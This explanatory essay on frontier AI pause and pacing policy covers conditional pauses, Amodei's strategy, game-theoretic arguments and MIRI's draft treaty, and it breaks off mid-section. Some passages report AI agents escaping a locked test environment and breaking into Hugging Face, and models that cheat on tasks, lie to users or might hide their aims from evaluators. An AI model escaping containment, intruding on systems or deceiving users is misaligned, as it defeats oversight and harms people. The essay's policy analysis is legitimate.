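# Can frontier AI be restrained while others continue, or should the compute go to safety work at the frontier?

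## The argument that others will continue anyway

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the research that produces the next systems. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were there by late 2026. Building such systems takes compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment with AI, most of which comes from specialised chips. A government could try to restrict the most powerful models by, for example, forbidding training runs above a set amount of compute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for the model's power. But algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields, rises as methods improve, so a limit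 that blocks a dangerous model today may let an equally dangerous one through later.

People who want slower AI development have asked for two things, a pause and pacing. A pause would stop the training of more capable frontier systems for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. An example is a six-month stop on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Pacing would slow capability gains without stopping them. Anthropic took a small step of this kind in November 2026, when it adopted a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI in research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait slows recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it. Both demands reflect a worry that capability may grow faster than anyone learns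 how to align AI systems, which means making them pursue what their developers and users intend.

Both demands meet the same objection. Suppose some companies or states agree to hold back, and call them the coalition. Any company or state that the agreement does not bind is an outsider, and outsiders may carry on. Many people who would gladly see development slow down have concluded from this that careful developers should keep building. In steps, the argument runs:

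1. Outsiders will continue to develop frontier AI whatever the coalition does.
2. Restraint by some developers therefore changes who leads, but not whether the technology arrives.
3. Developers at the frontier can shape the technology and study it in ways that those behind cannot.
4. So careful developers should stay at the frontier and direct much of their compute to safety.

Statements 1 to 3 are factual claims about causes or the future, and evidence could show them to be false. Statement 4 is a recommendation, so it also depends on value judgements, mainly about how much it matters who leads and how much risk of catastrophe the benefits of AI can justify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is a factual claim and "undesirable" is largely a value judgement, and someone could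 accept either without the other.

Most of the disagreement seems to be about facts. Scott Alexander reports in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that David Manheim came away from a 2023 debate on pausing AI convinced that the vast majority of the participants' differences were about predictions, not values. Everyone in that debate already thought AI was dangerous, so his conclusion may not apply to people who don't.

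The argument also has gaps that are apparent before considering any evidence. Statement 2 concerns whether the technology arrives, not when. If a leader stops, a follower still needs time to reach the leader's current level, and that time, in months, is the lead. Amodei's figures, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, put the American companies usually within a few months of one another and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those numbers, one company stopping alone would delay the technology by a few months at most, and all the American companies stopping together might delay it by up to a year. The delay could be longer if followers have been drafting, which means progressing faster because a leader is ahead, through copied methods, cheaper data, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

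Someone can accept that outsiders will continue and still want those months, though their value depends on how people would use them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for people to learn much from them about aligning dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

The other gap is that statement 4 feeds back into statement 1. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races towards superintelligence to set a good example induces others to race as well. If so, the advice causes some of the outsiders' determination to continue, and treating that determination as fixed overstates the case for following the advice.

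### Who the others are

"Others will continue" means something different for a company outside a voluntary pact, a state outside a treaty, and a party that cheats in secret.

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down and a rival in the same country declined, the government could pass a law requiring the rival to slow down too. Amodei himself called for legislation in November 2026. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public, and he wanted compulsory rules like those for aviation and medicines. When all the competitors are in one jurisdiction, the argument that others will continue holds only until a legislature passes such a law.

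The coalition cannot legislate for a state that stays outside the treaty, but it can bargain with that state, refuse to sell it chips, or threaten it. In a 2023 survey of the options, Alexander was pessimistic about all three. He expected export refusals to slow a country such as China a little, until its own chips became good enough. After that, the coalition would need either "a diplomatic miracle" or some form of coercion, which would risk a wider conflict. An outside state can also help people in the pausing countries evade the pause. Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing in the same debate, predicted that illegal labs in those countries would rent training hardware abroad, and that the least safety-conscious researchers would work for labs in countries that had not paused, remotely if necessary. The claim that other states will continue is therefore a forecast about diplomacy, and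 it concerns very few governments if Dean Ball of OpenAI is right that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

Outsiders are not the only ones who might continue, since a party that has signed an agreement could cheat. A secret or sudden return to frontier development by such a party is called breakout. Willingness to sign does not rule it out, so the question is how long a hidden programme could run, and how far it could get, before anyone noticed. The same difficulty arises with a single company. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one.

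These cases need different remedies, and evidence about one is weak evidence about another. We can infer little about whether Beijing would refuse a treaty from the fact that a rival company would ignore a voluntary pledge.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

A company or country makes a unilateral pause whatever the others do, while a conditional pause takes effect only if the others pause too. The argument that others will continue anyway is strong against a long unilateral pause but much weaker against a conditional one, because the condition is meant to ensure that they stop. An opponent of a conditional pause also has to show that the others would never agree, or that they would agree and cheat.

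Debaters often skip that step. Alexander parodied the habit in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A Supporter proposes that America negotiate a transparent pause with China, enforceable on both sides. An Opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally because China would race ahead. The Supporter then suggests real objections the Opponent could raise instead. China might refuse to sign, or sign and defect. The benefits of AI might be too great to delay, or losing existing chatbots might hurt the economy. The Supporter has some sort of answer to each, for instance that China is losing the race and so has more reason to stop, or that each side could monitor the other's data centres less intrusively than past nuclear inspections. The Opponent takes up none of these objections and keeps repeating that pausing alone would be foolish.

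Alexander wrote both parts of the dialogue, so it isn't evidence of how common the mistake is, but it does include evidence of what advocates want. The campaign group PauseAI asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a halt, wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt so that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

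The Supporter's conclusion that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" is a little too strong. The forecasting group AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the offer is serious, and then trying very hard for an international deal (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The pause would start without waiting for other countries, but its length would depend on what China does.

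In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did too. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge "that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. That criticism seems right about a company that names its condition and then does nothing to bring it about, but it is less fair to a government that makes the same offer and sends negotiators.

Confusingly, "conditional pause" also has a second meaning. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the condition is that tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has made a pledge of this type, to pause development when a model reaches the "critical" tier of its safety policy until it can build better controls (Nolan, 2026,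 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A company can make that pledge whatever its rivals do, so a pause can be conditional in this sense and still be unilateral.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 letter

The public argument began in earnest on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Its signatories called on all AI labs, not one company alone, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Asked whether other countries would catch up, the Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for that. This answer defends only a short pause, and on Amodei's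 estimate of the leads in late 2026, it would no longer hold between American companies.

The labs went on training. That autumn Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted the debate from which Manheim drew his lesson, and everyone taking part took the danger seriously. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI would leap forward when it ended instead of advancing in steps that researchers could study (the debaters called this compute overhang). The most careful companies were also the most likely to comply, so they would fall behind without any benefit.

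Participants defended more specific positions. Some wanted a "surgical" pause, timed for just before AI becomes dangerous and lasting as long as the lead over competitors allows. In Alexander's example, if China is two years behind, the West pauses for just under two years. A leading lab could in theory do this without anyone's agreement, but it would need to know how close the danger was and how big its lead was, and it might know neither. Manheim wanted a pause that would last until a regulator existed to vet frontier models. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which would have to deal with countries that do not take part and with algorithmic progress that might one day make dangerous training possible on a laptop. Belrose opposed any pause.

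On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies joined the calls for preparations to slow down by publishing a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build frontier models, and the number soon passed 1,200. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of development across the whole frontier, and that the American government should support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that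 "they don't want a pause".

The timing was partly due to an accident. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to harden, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

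The letter is limited evidence about whether outsiders will continue. The signatories know the pressure first-hand, and some were blunter than the joint text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But the signatories were a small part of the workforce. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a tally by Andrew Trask that puts them at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, with senior people over-represented. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. People who have not stopped also have a motive to believe that nobody can stop alone. And companies have slowed down alone, if briefly. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, and Anthropic put off its next model in November with no agreement from its rivals. The record fits a weaker claim,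 that no leading company will hold back alone for long.

The signatories also did not agree on what the tools would be for. Ball did not know whether anyone would ever need to use them. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was not a signatory, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" and said security measures would be futile once recursive self-improvement began in earnest.

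These disputes have produced three positions. The first is the conclusion of the argument above, that careful developers should stay at the frontier and spend much of their compute on making AI safe. The second is that the major powers should stop together under a binding international agreement, with enough monitoring that none has to trust the others. The third is that the leader should slow down when the danger is close, with or without a treaty, giving up some of its lead to gain time.

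## The case for staying at the frontier

Amodei is perhaps the most prominent defender of the first position, and he runs a company that practises it. When he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026, he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first reason does not apply to a pause that China joins, which would leave him with only the other two. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say outright whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would not.

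In September, Amodei described the danger from China in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and disputes. He argued that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. On this view, any slowdown must leave China behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, protect models better against theft and act against unauthorised distillation.

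Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His case for these benefits is partly personal, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about the timing, people whom AI would have saved would die because of a pause of several years. That is a serious harm, but it doesn't rule out a pause, because a catastrophe could prevent the cures altogether rather than delay them. Amodei himself now wants to slow down, which means accepting some delay.

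Amodei's third reason depends on his view that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Carefully built systems would also be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. "With the right choices, we can make them very small," he writes of the risks. He doesn't claim that things will go well by default. In 2025 he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

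Mowshowitz calls this a theory of alignment through operational excellence. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the same will hold for much stronger ones. Lifland objects to the timetable. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Someone could agree with Amodei that powerful AI can be built safely and still agree with Lifland that there isn't enough time to do it.

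### The race to the top

A careful company controls only its own models, so Amodei has to explain how it could make other companies' models safer. He calls his answer the "Race to the Top". The company publishes the methods it develops for shaping a model's behaviour and preventing misuse, so that rivals can adopt them. Its responsible practices attract talented people, and rivals copy the practices to stop losing recruits. It also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public and governments oversee the whole industry.

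Amodei's evidence is mostly about hiring. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits care about.

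A recent case shows that a rival may quickly copy a company's safety promise, but that both may fall short on its most burdensome part. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, and Amodei says that a White House accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Anthropic's example may not fully explain OpenAI's promise, because OpenAI had its own reasons to act after the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz praises both promises but says that neither company has given evaluators full access, because both have intellectual property to hide and real access is expensive and annoying.

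Competition also pushes companies to compromise on safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Amodei agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and offers the race to the top as a counterweight. He has not shown which is stronger, and the hiring stories can't settle the question, because they concern practices that rivals could match without giving up much.

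Amodei denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". His strategy is to lead by example, which, unlike such a race, allows a company to slow down. He adds in a footnote that the example still works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for being first among companies. If a company in second place has most of the influence and causes less of the acceleration that he admits comes with leading, second place may be better. Between countries, however, he wants the democracies to stay first.

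### Winning without a safety condition

American officials draw a simpler conclusion from the same premise about China. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". He also argued that winning would help deal with the risks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

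Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the stakes in the strongest terms. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (Bloomberg, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He concluded, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

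These officials do give some weight to safety. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wants "some guardrails, some safety measures" so long as America keeps its edge. In May, Bessent spoke of finding the "exact calculus between innovation and safety", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. But no one says in these remarks how much danger would justify giving up part of the lead. Amodei, who says he agrees with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, would give up some of America's lead for the sake of safety and says he would stop altogether if he came to think AI could not be built safely.

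David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, opposes a general pause but supports individual companies that choose to slow down. He told CBS that China will race ahead "if we just pause all development", but also said of the companies, "If you can't control it, then don't do it" (Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he supports any company that slows down because its unreleased models are frightening, and tells its leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". These views are consistent only if he expects the other American companies to keep going. If all the leaders want to slow down at once, as several said they did that September, and each follows his advice, the result would be the national slowdown he warns against.

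The official line may soon be challenged. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Johnson is due to lose the speakership in January. But Trump will still be president, and the Associated Press expects Democrats who want guardrails to struggle to get them.

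### The claim that no one can pause

Others think a pause is impossible no matter who is in charge or how careful they are. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay posted on a discussion forum, argues this using game theory. In a repeated game, players can keep cooperating as long as the future value of cooperation exceeds what a player gains by cheating once. The essay argues that the race to superintelligence breaks this condition because, at some level of capability, the leader improves so fast that rivals give up, and a player who reaches that level by cheating never faces retaliation. It adds that the others could not see the cheating coming, since the decisive research might look like ordinary safety work until the last moment.

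Cooperation doesn't need a game that might last for ever, so one step in this argument is too quick. If *p*ₜ is the chance that someone crosses the threshold in period *t*, the chance that nobody ever does is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ₜ), which stays above zero only if the sum of the *p*ₜ is finite. The essayist expects the sum to grow without limit, which would make the game certain to end eventually, and concludes that cooperation fails. But if each round has a 1% chance of being the last, the game is also certain to end, yet the players can expect about 100 rounds, which may be enough to make cheating unprofitable. The essayist partly concedes this in a footnote, but replies that here the cheat chooses to end the game and collects a prize for doing so, which means the argument depends on the prize.

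The essayist compares the options using minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a player got and the best they could have got. A player who pauses risks permanent subordination to a rival who cheats in secret, while one who cheats risks only sanctions or military strikes. Under this rule, cheating is the better choice however dangerous the technology is.

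A commenter replied that the AI itself might win, and then the cheat would lose along with everyone else. To see how much this changes, suppose that winning is worth 100, the status quo 0, subordination −200 and losing control to the AI −1,000. Suppose also, leaving aside the penalty for getting caught, that a system nobody can control would be uncontrollable whoever built it.

| What is true | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from cheating | Regret of pausing | Regret of cheating |
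|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, rival cheats | −200 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Controllable, rival pauses | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Uncontrollable, rival cheats | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncontrollable, rival pauses | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The worst regret is 300 for pausing and 1,000 for cheating, so pausing is now the better choice under the essayist's own rule. The numbers are invented, but the result is the same for any numbers that make losing control bad enough.

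Amodei would reject the assumption that control doesn't depend on who builds the system. If a careful developer could have kept control where a reckless rival loses it, a player who pauses while the rival builds can also regret pausing, by as much as 1,100 in this example. This seems to be the central disagreement, since the case for staying at the frontier gets stronger the more safety depends on the builder. The essayist gives Amodei some support, telling the commenter that a pause would favour the cheats who are willing to cut every corner.

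### Whether someone else would do it anyway

People who work on dangerous technology often say that if they stopped, someone else would take their place. This replaceability argument is fairly good for a single engineer whose employer has other applicants. It is much weaker when applied to Anthropic. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier, and one of two leading companies is much harder to replace than an engineer.

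Complete replaceability would also undermine the case for staying at the frontier, because if Anthropic's presence changed nothing, its safety work would change nothing either. Amodei instead claims that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist. This implies that Anthropic has influence, so any assessment of the claim has to count the harmful influence as well as the good. Suppose a company's presence lowers the chance of disaster by *b*, but also brings dangerous systems forward by *d* months, and each month of preparation would have lowered the chance by *m*. Then its presence helps only if *b* is greater than *d* × *m*.

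Amodei thinks extra time was worth little in 2023 and is worth far more now, which bears on *m*. If he is right, early acceleration did little harm, because it brought the whole process forward without shortening the period in which researchers have useful models to study. This is a decent defence of founding Anthropic. The argument is weaker for laws and treaties, which take years to negotiate whether or not good models exist. It also counts against speeding up the frontier now, when by his account the months matter most. Amodei seems to accept this, since he now argues for slowing down.

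Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so *b* and *d* are guesses. A sceptic can reasonably put *d* high, because a successful company gives its rivals methods to copy and a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz, who blames Anthropic for drawing others into the race, might accept that if the "top" were high enough, but he considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". A commenter on the forum essay goes further and argues that alignment work at a big company makes the world worse, because the company's owners use the results to race harder.

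Amodei's best reply is that Google and OpenAI already knew that AI was valuable and were already racing, and that without Anthropic they would have had less reason to compete on safety. It is plausible that they would have raced without Anthropic, but less plausible that they would have raced as fast, because speed depends on how close the competition is.

The same effect can occur between countries. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said that China will never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, and "that is why China is so committed to push forward AI leadership". He doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but he describes an American bid for the lead as a cause of the Chinese effort. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, as calling even Amodei's proposal to slow down an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony".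 An American who says the lead must come first should expect people in China to take the rest of the message less seriously.

### How dangerous a rival's lead would be

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need AI for defence and for their economies. But he says that Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries might lead in cyber offence, robotics, scientific discovery and the use of AI in factories. To matter, a lead would have to create a specific gap, such as a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. The gap would also have to last beyond the next model release. And a better benchmark score doesn't supply the minerals, factories, energy and trained people that drones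 need.

Defenders of the lead can answer that recursive self-improvement makes a general lead more important than Bauschard allows. A small advantage in AI research could grow, and then spread to weapons design, cyber operations and manufacturing. Amodei thinks this process has begun across the industry. But the argument holds only if the advantage grows faster than the rival can copy it, and it does little to show how soon better designs would turn into working drones. It makes the danger plausible but doesn't establish how large a lead is dangerous, and a government would need to know that before deciding how much of its own lead it could safely give up.

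Bauschard also says Amodei contradicts himself by treating AI as uncontrollable in general but obedient when China has it. This seems unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that the Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, or might keep control and use them for conquest. Amodei's argument is weaker where he contrasts these projects with American companies that are "carefully preventing" the same risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. If American developers can't yet control their systems reliably, an American lead protects the world from Chinese drones but not from loss of control.

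A large lead may also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This risk reduces the safety benefit of a large lead.

### Commercial interest

Anthropic has a great deal to gain from the conclusion that it should continue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since it was not enough to delay the share sale. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Sacks, who agrees with Karpf about little else, suspects Amodei of wanting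 rules that hinder newer rivals, and adds that the companies face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

Having a commercial motive for an argument doesn't make the argument wrong. Amodei can also say that commercial success is part of the plan, because a company that runs out of money can't stay at the frontier or set an example there. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to do the right thing. Mowshowitz concludes that it sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't.

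Since Karpf wrote, Amodei has also asked for rules that could hurt his own company. His November proposals would let the government block a frontier developer's internal training as well as its releases. He opposes any weakening of existing liability law and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that only wanted to prevent regulation would be unlikely to ask for these rules. But this doesn't fully answer Karpf, because a rule that makes every developer do what Anthropic already does burdens Anthropic less than it burdens its rivals.

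How much to discount a claim for self-interest should depend on who can check it. Anyone can examine the argument that China would not stop, so it matters little who makes it. Claims that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", or that its next model is safe enough to train, rely on information that the company controls and judgements that it profits from. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* sensibly concludes that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

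### What would make Anthropic stop

Amodei says that if Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this or why he would then act on it. The promise has no obvious trigger, because each failure can show that one method didn't work while leaving hope for the next. After the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, but this persuaded him only to slow down, not to stop.

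Some results would be harder to dismiss. Models might keep attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack, even after developers had applied their best training and safeguards. Or independent evaluators might no longer be able to tell an aligned model from one that was hiding its aims. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is already getting harder to understand why models do what they do. Anthropic could name such results in advance, along with who would judge them, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promise.

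Other evidence would undermine the strategy even if safe AI is possible. If rivals copied only the safety practices that were easy to adopt, the race to the top would not justify the acceleration it brings. The first of Amodei's three reasons would no longer hold if China agreed to a halt that others could verify.

If Anthropic concluded that nobody could build such systems safely, just leaving the frontier would not be enough, because its rivals would still be building them. Anthropic would also have good reason to campaign for its rivals to stop.

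## The case for a binding international halt

Supporters of a binding international halt accept that those outside it would keep developing frontier AI if nothing stopped them. They want the agreement to prevent this by bringing in most countries, keeping the necessary chips from the rest, and stopping anyone who still tries to build the technology. The most detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, for decades if necessary, until people can build superintelligence safely.

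Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft treaty uses a narrower test of whether an AI could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely run that test, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### What being first is worth

The premise behind the treaty comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If that is right, building it first has no benefit, and Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead would lose its force because an American superintelligence would be just as deadly.

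Scher and colleagues give reasons to take this seriously but don't try to prove it. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more inside a model, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to explain why the model made a choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Today's models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. If developers can't fix these easier problems, Scher and colleagues see little reason to expect them to solve the harder ones in time.

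They also make a weaker argument, that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to justify a halt. But if the chance is 10%, a country has some reason to build superintelligence first, since it would have a 90% chance of surviving and would rather own the superintelligence than live under a rival's.

The previous section used invented payoffs of 100 for winning, 0 for the status quo, −200 for subordination and −1,000 for losing control. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence is uncontrollable, whoever builds it, and *r* the chance that the rival keeps to a halt. Building yields 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* on average. Halting yields 0 if the rival also halts, and an average of −200(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* if it doesn't. Halting is therefore better when *r* is greater than 300(1 − *p*) / (200 + 800*p*).

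| Chance that nobody could control it | Confidence in the rival needed to justify halting |
|---|---|
| 5% | No level is high enough |
| 10% | 96% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | Any at all |

The less likely a government thinks disaster is, the more it needs to trust its rival before halting. A government that is sure of disaster needs almost no trust, while one that puts the risk at 10% should halt only if it is almost certain that its rival will too, so its decision depends almost entirely on inspections. The exact percentages come from invented numbers, but the trade-off doesn't depend on them. If Amodei is right that whether AI stays under control depends on who builds it, halting is harder to justify for anyone who thinks they are the more careful builder.

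The halt also has to cover more than two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before the next country reached their level.

### What the draft treaty requires

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that would run the system day to day. MIRI also counts Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and a Dutch company makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. Taiwan's status makes signing awkward, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear Non-Proliferation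 Treaty, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement.

The treaty would limit training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
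| Above 10²³, when further training a model older than the treaty | Banned |

These limits are strict enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The proposal's preferred target is what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it uses computation as a stand-in and sets the ceiling low.

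Limits on training would mean little if countries could hide their chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities open to inspection. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and could destroy them only under supervision. A cluster just small enough to escape these rules would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and almost two years to perform 10²⁴. Gathering the chips in a few known places also makes them easier to disable, which is meant to deter members from breaking out of the agreement.

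The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of progress by itself. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections.

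This seems to be the hardest part of the treaty to get right. A narrow ban would miss unexpected discoveries, while a broad one would stop a lot of harmless science. The paper admits that its ban may have to be fairly broad within AI.

The draft may also be going out of date, because it is mainly about training. It warns that the halt has to come before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use. After that, governments would have to control how people run existing models, which would take more invasive measures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did nothing close to catastrophic damage, but the break-in is a reason to doubt that a treaty signed in 2027 could leave existing models unregulated.

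### Countries that refuse to join

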